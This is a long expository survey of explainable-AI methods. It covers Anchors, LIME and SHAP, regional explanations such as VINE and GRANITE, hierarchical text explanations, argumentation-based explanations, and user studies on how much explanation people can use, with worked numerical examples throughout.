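On the income task, students with an anchor made predictions for 43% of cases, and students with a LIME explanation for 89%. The anchor group's predictions were all correct. The LIME group got more cases right, roughly 61% of the total, but also got about 28% wrong. Which explanation is better depends on how harmful a confident mistake would be. After a second explanation, the two groups did about equally well on this task, with 87.4% correct for anchors and 89.9% for LIME. Students were faster with anchors, taking 13 seconds per prediction after one explanation, compared with 28.5 for LIME. Guidotti and colleagues, writing the same year, found no real experiments on reading time in the work they surveyed.

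Anchors do badly on borderline cases, where almost any change to the input alters the output. In one example, the model gave a 57% probability that a man earned more than $50,000 a year, and the anchor needed nine conditions, so it applied to hardly anyone else. Ribeiro and colleagues thought a LIME explanation might be more informative in such cases, as long as the reader didn't generalise from it.

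Anchors is meant to maximise coverage, but according to *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023), its default software minimises rule length instead. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), a forerunner of Anchors, had similarly looked for the shortest precise rule, on the grounds that longer rules cover fewer cases. But a shorter rule can sometimes cover fewer cases than a longer one. A rule with one rare condition may cover 1% of cases, while a rule with two common conditions covers 25%.

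*Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods* (2024) compared Anchors with rules taken from the structure of tree-based models. Anchors was usually more precise. For the most complex type of model, the tree-based rules had higher coverage on every dataset where the comparison was possible, but their precision was mostly between 80% and 90%. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that researchers still widely use Anchors as a baseline. *MAnchors* (2025) speeds up the search for rules by reusing and adapting earlier ones.

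### Averaging SHAP values

SHAP takes a different route from single cases to a global picture, using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a payoff fairly among players. In *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models*, Carrillo, Cantú and Noriega (2021) describe how the feature values act as the players in a prediction. Each feature value's Shapley value is its average contribution to the prediction across all possible combinations of the others.

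Before anything is known about an applicant, the probability that the lender approves is 62.5%. For the applicant with a high income, no default and no guarantor, the actual output is 1, which leaves a difference of 0.375 to divide among the four features. Income and the clean record each get +0.29, the missing guarantor gets −0.21, and the postcode gets 0. These add up to 0.375, apart from rounding.

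Because the values share a scale, analysts can average them over many cases, usually after dropping the signs. A plain average is useless here because each of the lender's features averages exactly zero. A high income, for example, adds to the prediction for some applicants, and a lower income subtracts the same amount for others. The average absolute values are 0.375 for the guarantor, 0.125 for income, 0.125 for the default record and 0 for the postcode.

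This ranking is correct as an average, but it doesn't show the difference between applicants with a guarantor and those without. Recalculating the values among applicants without a guarantor gives 0.25 each for income and the default record, and 0 for the guarantor.

Dropping the signs also removes the direction of an effect. Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, illustrate the problem with a model whose output is

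3·X₁·X₂ + X₃ + 2·X₄,

where X₂ is equally often 1 and −1. Raising X₁ by one unit adds 3 to the output in half the cases and subtracts 3 in the other half. A plot of its average effect is a flat line at zero. Average absolute SHAP values would show that X₁ matters, but not that it works in opposite directions.

One remedy is to draw a separate line for each case. Carrillo and colleagues explain that opposite effects then no longer cancel out, and that lines with different shapes reveal an interaction between features. With thousands of cases, however, the lines cover each other up. SHAP's developers tried another remedy, which was to group cases with similar SHAP values. According to *VINE*, they labelled the groups by hand, for example as people with a low predicted income because they were young and single.

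### Explanations for groups of cases

VINE automates the grouping and the labelling. For each feature, it draws the individual lines and clusters those with similar slopes. It then looks for the single condition that best separates each cluster from the other cases, and merges clusters whose conditions are nearly the same. The user sees the average line for all cases, with a few labelled exceptions.

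In data on hourly bicycle rentals, the average line for the time of day peaks at the morning and evening rush hours. VINE adds a line for weekends and holidays, when the peaks are much weaker. Another exception is that rentals rise especially sharply on warm winter days. A company that saw only the average might cut its winter fleet and lose that business.

VINE's main numerical test checked whether these conditions involved features that really interact. A standard statistic ranked the interactions in three datasets. The feature in VINE's condition was among the top three in 60.5%, 64.2% and 65.7% of explanations, compared with 30%, 23.1% and 27.3% expected by chance. In all three datasets, an algorithm also reconstructed the model's predictions better from VINE's lines than from the average lines. This result shows how much information the plots contain, not how much a person would get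 from them.

Some of the regions VINE found describe cases that never occur. In the bicycle data, for example, it found unusually low predictions for spring days between July and December. This can happen because VINE draws its lines by changing one feature while keeping the others fixed.

MUSE, which Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues published in 2019, lets the user choose the groups, whereas VINE's algorithm chooses them automatically. MUSE produces rules on two levels, with outer conditions that define a group and inner rules that describe the model's behaviour within it, and the user can name the features for the outer conditions. An auditor of the lender could ask for groups by postcode and see that the inner rules are the same for each one, which indicates that postcode has no effect. A loan adviser could ask for groups by guarantor and learn that income matters in only one of them.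 VINE or a ranking of features might not answer the auditor's question, because both describe the effects that features have, and postcode has none.

GRANITE, from 2026, gives regional explanations a clearer goal. It compares two measures of a feature's effect. The pure effect is what the feature contributes alone, averaged over the values of the other features. The full effect also includes its interactions with them. If the two match within a region, the feature's effect there doesn't depend on the other features, and a simple description is enough.

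The method therefore builds a decision tree, choosing the splits that most reduce the gap between the two measures. A tree for the lender could first separate out the applicants with a guarantor, all of whom the lender approves, and then divide the rest by income. The lender refuses all those without a high income and decides the others on their default record alone. After these two splits, no interactions remain, and the three regions together give the lender's whole rule.

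On the bicycle data, Herbinger and colleagues measured how much of the original gap remained in cases they had not used to find the regions. For three types of model, one level of splits left 26% to 30% of the gap, two levels left 10% to 12%, and three levels left 3% or 4%. Across all the comparisons, three levels left 2% to 16%. GRANITE can also reduce differences that arise when features are correlated.

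Three levels of splits produce at most eight regions, which many readers can manage. But the test measures the same quantity that the method minimises, and it involved no readers. GRANITE works best when effects change abruptly, as they do between working days and weekends. If an effect changes gradually, the tree may need many regions to follow it. Herbinger and colleagues show that VINE and several later methods are special cases of their framework. They prefer trees to clusters because clusters are often hard to describe, while a tree defines each region by its splits.

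### Instability, and whether the pieces add up

Critics of local explanations say that the explanation of a single case can change even when the case and the model stay the same, and that a collection of such explanations may not explain the model as a whole.

Some of the instability comes from random sampling. LIME generates different copies each time, so two runs can give different weights. Larger samples reduce this problem, but not the instability caused by the choice of neighbourhood. The four sets of weights for the lender's applicant involved no random sampling, and they still ranked the features differently. Amoukou and Brunel cite a theoretical analysis from 2020 in which changing one of LIME's settings makes the weight of an important feature vanish.

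Amoukou and Brunel go further in their own objection, arguing that even exact calculations can credit features that play no part in a case. One of their test models returns X₁ + X₂ when X₆ is zero or negative, and X₃ + X₄ when it is positive. When X₆ is negative, the explanation should credit X₁ and X₂. But the Shapley calculation also uses the model's expected output when X₆ is unknown, so it can credit X₃ and X₄ too.

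They compared LIME and Shapley values with their regional method, R-LOCO, which groups cases by how much the prediction suffers without each feature. The table shows how many of the truly relevant features each method ranked at the top, leaving out those that only select the formula:

| Model being explained | R-LOCO | LIME | Shapley values | One global ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear formulas | 97% | 53% | 41% | 50% |
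| Curved formulas | 86% | 43% | 30% | 50% |
| Formulas with interactions | 67% | 44% | 44% | 50% |

By this measure, the two local methods did about as well as a single ranking for all cases, or worse. The test favours R-LOCO, though, because the tested models consist of separate regions with a different formula in each. LIME did far better in its developers' test, which used simpler models of text. If a feature raises the output in one region and lowers it equally in another, the standard version of R-LOCO can't separate the two regions, because it squares the differences and loses their sign.

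Part of the dispute is about what the numbers mean. When the lender approves someone with a high income, no default and a guarantor, income gets a Shapley value of 0.08. This correctly measures how much knowing the income changes one's expectation of the decision, averaged over what else one might know. But most readers probably want to know what the decision depended on, and for that 0.08 is misleading, because changing this applicant's income would not have changed the decision.

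On real diabetes data, R-LOCO outperformed the other methods at finding the features that mattered for accuracy. Grouping cases by their SHAP values and averaging within each group did no better than using the individual values. This suggests that grouping helps only when the groups reflect the different ways the model behaves.

On the second complaint, Carrillo and colleagues think people can build a global understanding from single cases by way of groups. This works for the lender because each of its four anchors states its conditions and is never wrong within them, so together they give the full rule. LIME's explanations A and B can't be combined this way because neither specifies which applicants it applies to. Even a set of anchors usually describes only part of a model, and two anchors with different predictions can apply to the same case. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local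 Explanations* (2022) averages the precision of anchors over all cases to get a global score. A high score means the anchors are reliable where they apply, but they may still leave parts of the model undescribed.

Precision also doesn't measure what happens outside the rule. *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) proposes multiplying the share of cases inside a region that get the output by the share of cases outside it that do not. For the lender's approvals, "guarantor" scores 1 × 0.75 = 0.75, since the lender refuses six of the eight applicants without one. "High income and no past default" scores 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, although both rules have perfect precision. Only the full rule scores 1. For a neural network, the exact region is usually too irregular to read, so Chen and colleagues search for the highest-scoring region they can find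 with a simple shape.

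## Explanations that open up part by part, 2018 to 2026

Researchers have built explanations that start with a summary and open up into smaller parts. These are for readers who want to understand a single output better, which covering more cases does not help them do. Some divide the input into phrases and words, while others divide the reasoning into arguments for and against the output. The parts may fail to explain the whole, because a model's behaviour also depends on how it combines them.

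### Why word scores mislead

LIME and SHAP usually give each word of a text its own score. To see what can go wrong, suppose a classifier gives the review "Acting not bad" an 80% probability of being positive. The probability is 40% if the classifier sees only "not", 10% if it sees only "bad", and 50% if it sees no words. Adding or removing "acting" never changes the probability.

Someone could score a word by showing it alone, by deleting it from the full review or by calculating its Shapley value. In percentage points, the results are:

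| Unit | Shown alone | Lost when deleted | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| "acting" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "not" | −10 | +70 | +30 |
| "bad" | −40 | +40 | 0 |
| "not bad" as one unit | +30 | +30 | +30 |

Depending on the method, "bad" counts against the review, in its favour or not at all. None of these calculations is wrong, but they don't show that "not" reverses the effect of "bad". All three methods give the same result when they treat the two words as a single unit.

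### Trees of words and phrases

*Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions* (Singh, Murdoch and Yu, 2018) introduced agglomerative contextual decomposition (ACD), a method that finds such units automatically. ACD follows a group of words through a neural network and splits the result of every layer into the group's contribution and everything else, which always add up to the network's actual result. Because it works on every layer, ACD needs access to the network's internals, unlike LIME.

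ACD first scores each word alone. It puts the highest-scoring words into a tree, tries extending each by a neighbouring word, and gives priority to the extensions that raise the score most. It repeats this with the resulting phrases until it has used the whole sentence. For "not very good", the tree shows that "very good" is strongly positive and that adding "not" makes the phrase negative.

The tree can also show where a mistake arises. One network wrongly classified a film review as positive. It had correctly scored "a great ensemble cast" as positive and a longer phrase, about the cast failing to lift the film out of the ordinary, as negative. The error appeared only when the network combined the two phrases, so a list of word scores would not have located it.

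HEDGE, which Chen, Zheng and Ji (2020) presented in *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection*, works in the opposite direction and needs only the model's outputs. It starts with the whole text and repeatedly cuts it at the weakest link. For two neighbouring pieces a and b, it measures the link as

f(a and b) − f(a) − f(b) + f(neither),

where f is the probability of the predicted label when only those pieces are visible. It averages this quantity over versions of the text that show or hide the pieces next to them.

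For "Acting not bad", a cut after "acting" gives 80 − 50 − 80 + 50 = 0, and a cut after "not" gives 80 − 40 − 10 + 50 = 80. HEDGE cuts where the result is lower, so it separates "acting" first and keeps "not bad" together until the last step. It scores each piece on its own by the margin between the predicted label and the most likely other label. "Not bad" gets 80 − 20 = 60, and "bad" gets 10 − 90 = −80.

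Chen and colleagues used the trees to compare two networks on a positive review containing the words "not a bad". BERT, the more accurate network, kept the phrase together and correctly classified the review as positive. The other network missed the link between "not" and "bad" and classified it as negative.

One weakness of HEDGE's formula is that it cuts where the value is lowest, not where it is closest to zero, so it quickly separates words that interact strongly against the predicted label. Another weakness is that HEDGE's pieces always consist of adjacent words. *PE* (2024) criticises HEDGE for ignoring links between words that are further apart, and reports that a later method without this restriction is slow. The word pairs that Sun compared can capture distant links, such as between "Rodney" in a claim and "Rodney" in the evidence for it, but a text of 100 words has 4,950 pairs.

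The evidence that the trees themselves help people is weak. Singh and Murdoch's team asked eleven graduate students to pick the more accurate of two networks, one of which the team had damaged by scrambling some of its weights. On film reviews, the students did significantly better with ACD than with two older methods, but not significantly better than with the same scores without a tree. On photographs, ACD was the only method that beat guessing, but its lead over the others was not statistically significant. The students ranked ACD highest for inspiring trust on both kinds of data, but that doesn't show they understood the network better.

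In a test of HEDGE, nine online workers guessed a network's predictions for 100 film reviews. Their guesses matched the predictions 89% of the time with explanations from HEDGE, 85% with LIME and 68% with ACD. The workers saw only the highest-scoring phrase, cut to at most five words, so the test shows that HEDGE picks good phrases but not whether the tree helps anyone.

### Opening only some of a long text

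A complete HEDGE tree for a 500-word article would have 499 cuts, far more than anyone would read. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) describes MExGen, which splits only the parts of the input that seem to matter. MExGen explains models that generate text, such as article summarisers. Because these models produce text rather than a single probability, MExGen first needs a number to explain. This can be the probability of the original output or, if the model doesn't reveal probabilities, the similarity between the original output and the output for an altered input.

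MExGen scores whole sentences first. It then divides the highest-scoring ones into phrases or words, keeps the others whole, and scores everything again. Users can choose which sentences to divide, or they can stop at the sentence level.

The main variant, C-LIME, makes ten calls to the model for each unit of text. For an article with 20 sentences of 25 words, scoring every word would take 5,000 calls, while scoring every sentence would take 200. If MExGen then splits three sentences into five phrases each, scoring the resulting 32 units takes another 320 calls, for a total of 520. Computing exact Shapley values for the 20 sentences alone would take about a million calls.

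This saving can cause MExGen to miss influential phrases. If two phrases in a sentence have large but opposite effects, the sentence as a whole gets a low score, and MExGen does not break it down further unless the user intervenes.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested whether deleting the highest-ranked text changed the output more than deleting text chosen by PartitionSHAP, the standard method for text in the SHAP software. They gave PartitionSHAP at least as many calls. They also tried a cheap variant of MExGen that deletes one unit at a time and needs only one call per unit. Higher scores are better, but the scale differs between models:

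| Task | Model | C-LIME | One deletion at a time | PartitionSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very short news summaries | DistilBart | 14.7 | 14.1 | 10.7 |
| Very short news summaries | Flan-UL2 | 21.3 | 18.4 | 20.0 |
| Longer news summaries | DistilBart | 13.5 | 13.2 | 9.7 |
| Longer news summaries | Flan-UL2 | 31.7 | 28.3 | 30.7 |
| Answering questions | Flan-T5-Large | 61.2 | 59.9 | 59.4 |

Making ten times as many calls improved the score by only 2% to 4% for the two smaller models, but by 12% to 16% for Flan-UL2, which is much larger.

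A survey of 88 machine-learning practitioners at a technology company found no significant difference in preference between explanations with only sentences and those that also included phrases. The survey measured only preference, not what people could do with each version. Still, the result gives no reason to include phrases by default when users can open a sentence themselves.

### Arguments with numbers

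Phrases show which parts of an input matter, but readers may also want to see reasons for and against. Computational argumentation, a branch of AI, represents reasoning as a debate. An argument can be a sentence, a piece of evidence or even a group of neurons. One argument attacks another if it counts against it, and supports another if it counts in its favour. The debate can be drawn as a graph, with arguments as nodes and these relations as arrows.

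In the version that Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024) use in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, every argument has a base score from 0 to 1 for how convincing it is by itself. Its strength is what remains after its attackers and supporters have had their effect. A rule called DF-QuAD first combines the strengths of all the supporters:

s = 1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂)…

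It combines the attackers into a in the same way. An argument with base score b then has the strength

b + (1 − b)(s − a) if s is larger, or b − b(a − s) if a is larger.

If s and a are equal, the strength is simply b. Take the claim that milk is good for a cough, with invented scores:

| Argument | Role | Base score | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milk is good for a cough | The claim | 0.5 | 0.425 |
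| It is a traditional remedy | Supports the claim | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Warm drinks soothe the throat | Supports the claim | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| No scientific study confirms it | Attacks the claim | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Many traditional remedies don't work | Attacks the traditional-remedy argument | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The calculation starts with the arguments furthest from the claim. The attack on the traditional remedies argument reduces its strength to 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The two supporters then have a combined strength of 1 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65, against 0.8 for the attacker, so the claim's final strength is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.425. This is below the threshold of 0.5, so the claim is classified as false.

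A display can hide part of such a graph, but showing only base scores for the rest can mislead readers. If the last argument were hidden, a reader would calculate 0.8 on both sides and conclude that they were tied. Showing strengths instead would avoid the problem, because they already include the effect of the hidden branch.

Borg and Bex (2024), in *Minimality, necessity and sufficiency for argumentation and explanation*, study how to choose which part of a graph to show. Their graphs have attacks but no numbers. They leave out arguments that neither attack nor defend the one in question, even indirectly, and then look among the rest for those that are sufficient or necessary. Suppose two accepted arguments, B and C, both attack A. Either is sufficient to defeat A, and neither is necessary because the other would still defeat it. But if B and C share a premise, that premise is necessary.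 Here a finer explanation can be shorter than a coarse one, since a single premise replaces two whole arguments. Borg and Bex apply their approach to an argumentation system that the Dutch police use.

### Turning a network into a debate

In *Deep Argumentative Explanations* (2020), Albini, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues at Imperial College London applied the idea to neural networks. Their method treats parts of a network's layers as arguments about its output. For a network that sorts news articles by topic, they used three layers: the words of the article, 20 filters (units that respond to short word patterns) and the predicted topic.

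A standard technique then divides the network's output score among the filters, and each filter's share among the words. A filter supports the topic if its share is positive and attacks it if its share is negative, and words support or attack filters in the same way. An argument's strength is the size of its share, so it equals the total strength of the argument's supporters minus that of its attackers. The method does not use DF-QuAD, because the numbers come from the network.

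One article that the network classified as business news produced a graph of 73 arguments. Albini and colleagues designed the display to show only the three strongest supporters and attackers. Most people can't interpret a filter directly, so the display shows each one as a cloud of the phrases from the training articles that activate it most. At first, the colour of each word in the article shows its total effect on the topic. When the reader clicks on a filter, the colours change to show which words support or attack that filter.

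This second view can show effects that a list of word scores hides. For example, a word might add 3 points to the score for "business" through one filter and subtract 3 through another. Its total effect is zero, so it looks irrelevant until the reader opens one of the filters.

To test fidelity, the researchers made pairs of similar inputs, for instance by translating a text into French and back. They kept the pairs for which the model's probability changed by less than about 5 percentage points. Even then, activity in the middle layer differed by 19% to 41% on average, depending on the model, so the networks often reached similar outputs in different ways. When they kept only pairs with similar activity in the middle layer, the differences between the explanations shrank by 32% to 56%.

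They call this property "deep fidelity", and it is closer to faithfulness than to fidelity measured as the share of matching outputs. The test is fairly easy for their method because the strengths of the arguments come from activity inside the network and could hardly fail to reflect it. The test also doesn't check whether the phrase clouds, which are what people read, describe the filters correctly.

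In another experiment, 72 online participants without special expertise could understand the explanations, which generally agreed with their own judgement. The participants found them easier to understand, more insightful and better at inspiring trust than those from LIME and SHAP. The researchers used only articles that the network had classified with more than 95% confidence, to avoid blaming the explanations for the network's mistakes. This also excluded the close calls, in which arguments on both sides would matter most.

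### Revealing the arguments in turn

Readers of a clickable graph choose what to open next, but in *Interactive Explanations by Conflict Resolution via Argumentative Exchanges* (2023), what gets explained next depends on the disagreement between the machine and the human. Each starts with a private graph of arguments about the same claim. They take turns adding arguments to a shared graph, and each side also adds what it learns to its private graph. The exchange succeeds if they end up on the same side. The paper tested this with simulations.

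In *Free Argumentative Exchanges for Explaining Image Classifiers*, Kori, Rago and Toni (2025) removed the assumption that everyone agrees on what counts as an attack. They illustrate the change with two agents deciding whether to eat at a pizzeria. Each agent is in favour if it rates eating there at 0.6 or higher. The first knows that people recommend the place highly and gives a rating of 0.75. The second knows that the pizza has pineapple on it and gives a rating of 0.25. The first agent reveals the recommendation, and the second accepts it as a point in favour. The second then reveals the pineapple as an objection, but the first records it as a point in favour.

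DF-QuAD with base scores of 0.5 reproduces both starting values, so it can also be used to calculate how the exchange ends. The first agent now has two supporters and reaches 0.875. The second has one supporter and one attacker of equal strength and reaches 0.5, so the conflict remains. If both had to treat pineapple as an objection, as in the 2023 version, both would end at 0.5 and agree to eat elsewhere. A shared graph can therefore contain every argument without explaining why two parties disagree.

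Kori and colleagues explain an image classifier through a debate between two artificial agents that argue for different classes. The agents learn which features from the classifier's internal representation of the image to put forward as arguments. The method suits ambiguous images, in which the same feature may seem to favour either class. In the researchers' experiments, the debates were more faithful to the classifier than conventional explanations that don't use arguments.

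The debate is still a reconstruction, because it relies on a surrogate and the classifier itself never held a debate. The two new measures in the experiments, consensus and persuasion rate, describe debates between artificial agents, and an exchange that persuades an agent might not persuade or inform a person.

### Answers computed from the graph

Freedman and Dejl's team avoided reconstruction by making the graph part of the system that produces the answer. They ask a language model for one argument supporting a claim and one attacking it. In a deeper version, they also ask for one argument supporting and one attacking each of those two, which makes six in all. The model then rates how convincing each argument is, and DF-QuAD calculates the strength of the claim. If that strength is above 0.5, the system answers "true".

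Readers can follow this calculation and change it. In one example, the system wrongly rejected a claim because of an argument against it with a score of 0.9. When a user lowered that score to 0.5 because the argument was fallacious, the answer changed to "true". Freedman and colleagues prove that raising the score of an argument for a claim never lowers the claim's strength, and that raising the score of an argument against it never increases that strength. A user's change therefore can't move the claim's strength in the opposite direction to the one intended, but a mistaken user can still turn a right answer into a wrong one.

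How much the arguments contribute to the answer depends on the base score of the claim. The researchers tried a neutral score of 0.5, which leaves the decision entirely to the arguments, and the model's own estimate of whether the claim is true. They used 500 claims for each subject, half of them true. These are some of the accuracies:

| Claims and model | Ordinary chain of thought | Neutral start, 2 arguments | Neutral start, 6 arguments | Model's estimate, 2 arguments | Model's estimate, 6 arguments |
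|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions, GPT-4o mini | 79% | 74% | 78% | 81% | 81% |
| Multi-step questions, GPT-4o mini | 75% | 66% | 67% | 74% | 75% |
| Medicine, GPT-4o mini | 72% | 62% | 65% | 71% | 71% |
| Medicine, GPT-4o | 85% | 74% | 76% | 83% | 80% |

The system does about as well as a chain of thought when the claim's starting score is the model's own estimate, but accuracy drops by 3 to 9 points without that estimate. The paper's opening example is a claim that Spain once banned the works of the astronomer Johannes Kepler. The supporting argument scores 0.85, the attacking one scores 0.70, and the claim ends at 0.75. Under DF-QuAD, the claim must have started at about 0.71 to end at 0.75. From a neutral start, it would have reached 0.575. Most of the system's confidence in its answer therefore comes from the starting score, which is not explained in the graph.

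The explanation is entirely faithful to the last stage, which turns scores into an answer, but it doesn't cover how the language model wrote and rated the arguments earlier. Increasing the number of arguments from two to six didn't explain that earlier stage, and it improved accuracy mainly when the system had no estimate from the model to rely on. Freedman and colleagues left tests with human readers for later.

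### Explaining the parts and explaining the whole

In December 2025, *Explanation Beyond Intuition* proposed a criterion for when an explanation that divides a model into parts is complete. It represents the model as a graph of operations and requires a statement about what each part does, with evidence that the statement is true. Structural coverage is complete when these statements cover every operation in the model. Compositional coverage is complete when there are also statements, with evidence, about how the parts combine at every level up to the whole model. The paper argues that an explanation needs both kinds of coverage.

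This is convincing for a full account of a model. Someone who knows the lender's three relevant features but misses the "or" in its rule gets half the decisions wrong. Knowing only that the rule contains an "or" isn't enough either, because it doesn't tell a reader what the "or" connects. The misjudged film review shows the first problem in a real network, which handled both phrases correctly. An explanation that covered only the phrases would have missed the mistake.

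For other purposes, an explanation doesn't need to be complete. A loan applicant with a guarantor can learn exactly why the loan was approved without learning how the lender treats income and past defaults. How much there is to explain about how the parts combine also depends on their size. The lender's rule fits in one sentence, and a reader who understands it as a single unit has no parts to combine. The criterion doesn't determine how large the parts should be. The paper presents it as sufficient but not necessary, so a model that fails it may still be explainable.

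A harder case is a linear model with 10,000 features. Each feature has a known weight, which satisfies structural coverage, and a single statement can describe how the features combine, namely that the model adds up all the weighted features. The paper concludes that compositional coverage is likely to fail here unless the features fall into meaningful groups, but it also accepts that the single statement is formally valid. The statement fails a separate requirement, that the audience be able to understand and use the explanation, so complete coverage doesn't make an explanation comprehensible.

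The paper's argument about neural networks is weaker. A small network with 4 inputs, two layers of 16 neurons and one output has 336 connections, which form about 10¹⁰¹ possible subsets. The paper infers that nobody could find the meaningful parts, since every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer. There are too many subsets to check them all, but researchers can use the connection weights or the network's behaviour to narrow the search.

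As a demonstration, the paper explains PREDICT, a model that about a third of New Zealand's primary care practices use to estimate a patient's five-year risk of heart disease and stroke. The explanation has 12 statements about single predictors, four about groups such as demographics and treatments, and one about the whole. An AI tool wrote the first draft, and the researchers checked it against the original publications. The explanation is intended for academics who know predictive models, and the researchers treat the paper's readers as the people who verify it.

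One of the 12 statements is that each additional year of age raises the risk by about 7% to 8%. But PREDICT also includes terms that combine age with diabetes and age with blood pressure, so the figure can be exact only for people without diabetes who have average blood pressure. A reader who opens only the statement about age would not learn this.

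## Experiments on how much explanation people can use, 2013 to 2026

Neither the designers of LIME nor Wallis and Shortliffe measured how much explanation their users could handle. Later researchers measured this by varying the explanation while keeping the system the same.

The results of these experiments depend heavily on what they measured, because an explanation can do well on one measure and badly on another. Some tested understanding directly by asking people to describe a system or predict its output. Others timed people, or asked how satisfied they were, how well they thought they understood the system and how much they trusted it.

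### Truthful explanations and complete ones

In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (2013), Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues distinguished two ways to simplify an explanation. It can be made less sound, by describing the system less truthfully (for example, presenting a simpler model as if it were the real one), or less complete, by describing less of the system.

They built a program that recommended music. It found the 15 users of the music site Last.fm, out of about 200,000, whose listening best matched a participant's favourite artists. It took further artists from those users and chose songs with a set of 100 decision trees. Seventeen people with no background in computer science listened to up to eight songs, read explanations on paper and said after each song why they thought the program had picked it. Everyone got a full list of the song features the program could use. The rest depended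 on their group:

| Soundness | Completeness | Reason for choosing the song | Similar listeners shown | Program's certainty | Overview of the process |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | A sample of the real trees | 15 | yes | yes |
| Medium | Medium | One simplified tree | 10 | yes | no |
| High | Low | A sample of the real trees | 5 | no | no |
| Low | High | A single feature | 15 | yes | yes |

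The researchers scored each person's understanding by subtracting incorrect statements about the program from correct ones and converting the result to a scale from 0 to 10. The group with the fullest explanations had three of the four highest scores, and most of the medium group were near the bottom. People who saw the real trees but little else also had some of the lowest scores. The researchers had expected the fullest explanations to overwhelm people and the medium ones to work best.

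The single-feature explanations received the three lowest trust ratings. One reader couldn't understand why the program kept using loudness and never energy. This distrust was reasonable, since the real program did use other features, but the readers misjudged what was wrong. On average, they rated their explanations as slightly more truthful than complete, when the explanations were actually more complete than truthful.

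The study also allows a rough comparison of local and global explanations. The sheet about each song was local, and the overview, which described the procedure behind all of a person's recommendations, was global. People consulted the song sheet for almost every song and rarely looked at the overview. But half of those who referred to the overview described the process correctly, a higher share than for any other sheet. Kulesza and colleagues suggested letting users "drill up" from a concrete case to a more abstract account. The comparison wasn't controlled, because only two groups had the overview and people chose what to read. Those who looked at the overview may already have been more curious about the process. The song sheets also changed with every song, which probably drew attention to them.

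Each group had only four or five people, so a couple of unusually keen participants could also have produced the main result. The scoring may favour longer explanations, because people who have read more have more correct things to repeat. Every participant assumed at some point that the program used information it didn't have, such as the singer's tone of voice, even though the list of features they had been reading was complete.

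### Explaining a disappointing grade

Kulesza's participants studied the explanations in sessions of up to two hours. In everyday use, people may not look closely at an explanation unless the output surprises them. In *How Much Information?* (2016), Kizilcec tested this idea with 103 learners on an online course who graded each other's essays. The course adjusted the grades statistically to correct for harsh, lenient or careless graders.

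With low transparency, learners saw one sentence stating their grade. With medium transparency, they also read that the course had adjusted the grade for their peers' bias and accuracy, with a short account of the method. With high transparency, they saw the individual grades from their peers and the adjustments as well. Kizilcec counted a grade as disappointing if it was more than two points below the grade the learner had given their own essay. The table shows average trust in the grading on a scale from 0 to 6:

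| Transparency | Disappointing grade | Grade about as expected |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Medium | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| High | 2.77 | 3.89 |

Among learners who got roughly the grade they expected, trust did not differ significantly between the three versions. Disappointed learners trusted the grading much less than the others did when transparency was low or high, but about as much when it was medium. Kizilcec concluded that designers should aim for "not too little and not too much".

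However, the two larger explanations differed in content as well as length. The medium one told learners that the course had corrected for unfair graders, which is reassuring. The high-transparency one added the individual grades their peers had given them, which could bring back the disappointment. Kizilcec considered this possibility and the simpler one that the extra figures were confusing. Learners reported understanding the system better with medium than with high transparency, but nobody tested whether they did. This self-rating was also one of the four answers averaged into the trust score, so the experiment can't separate perceived understanding from trust.

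Lower trust isn't necessarily a worse result. A learner who finds that five peers gave widely different grades has learned something about how reliable the final grade is.

### Which additions slow readers down

Two explanations of the same length can differ greatly in how hard they are to read. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, measured how much difficulty each of several kinds of complexity adds. They recruited 900 people online for six experiments and analysed the results of the 367 who passed the practice questions and didn't pause too long over an answer.

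To keep prior knowledge from affecting the results, the researchers invented aliens who needed recipes in three of the experiments and medicines in the other three. Participants saw a set of if-then rules and some facts about an alien. They then chose a suitable recommendation, checked whether one the researchers supplied was suitable, or decided whether changing one fact would change that answer.

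The rule sets varied in length, in how often a condition recurred and in how many new concepts they introduced. A new concept was a combination of conditions that appeared in several rules. Some rule sets gave it a name and defined it once, and others spelled it out each time. In the lender's case, that is the difference between defining "sound finances" as a high income with no past default and repeating both conditions wherever they matter. These are the estimated effects on the time people took to answer correctly:

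| Change to the rules | Recipes | Medicines |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +1.0 seconds | +1.2 seconds |
| One more item in each line's recommendation | +1.6 seconds | +2.4 seconds |
| One more new concept | +5.9 seconds | +6.0 seconds |
| Naming the concepts instead of spelling them out | +7.9 seconds | +13.0 seconds |
| One more repetition of a condition | +0.9 seconds | +1.9 seconds |

The effect of repetition was not statistically significant, and the effects of length were significant for only one of the two subjects. New concepts added by far the most time. Going from two lines to ten added 8 or 9 seconds, while going from one new concept to five added about 24.

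The researchers were surprised that naming concepts slowed people down, since breaking complex reasoning into smaller pieces ought to make it easier. Each definition added a line, but three extra lines would account for only 3 or 4 seconds of the delay. Lage and colleagues thought that definitions might make the rules harder to scan. The experiment's design probably exaggerated the problem, because every question concerned a different alien, so nobody could learn a concept once and use it again. A doctor who reads explanations every day can reuse concepts, so these results don't show that Clancey was wrong to want MYCIN to mention weakened immunity.

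None of the changes had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. The researchers had asked people to put accuracy first and speed second, so difficult rules probably made them slower instead of less accurate. An earlier paper from the same project, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), also reported clear effects on speed and satisfaction and much weaker ones on accuracy.

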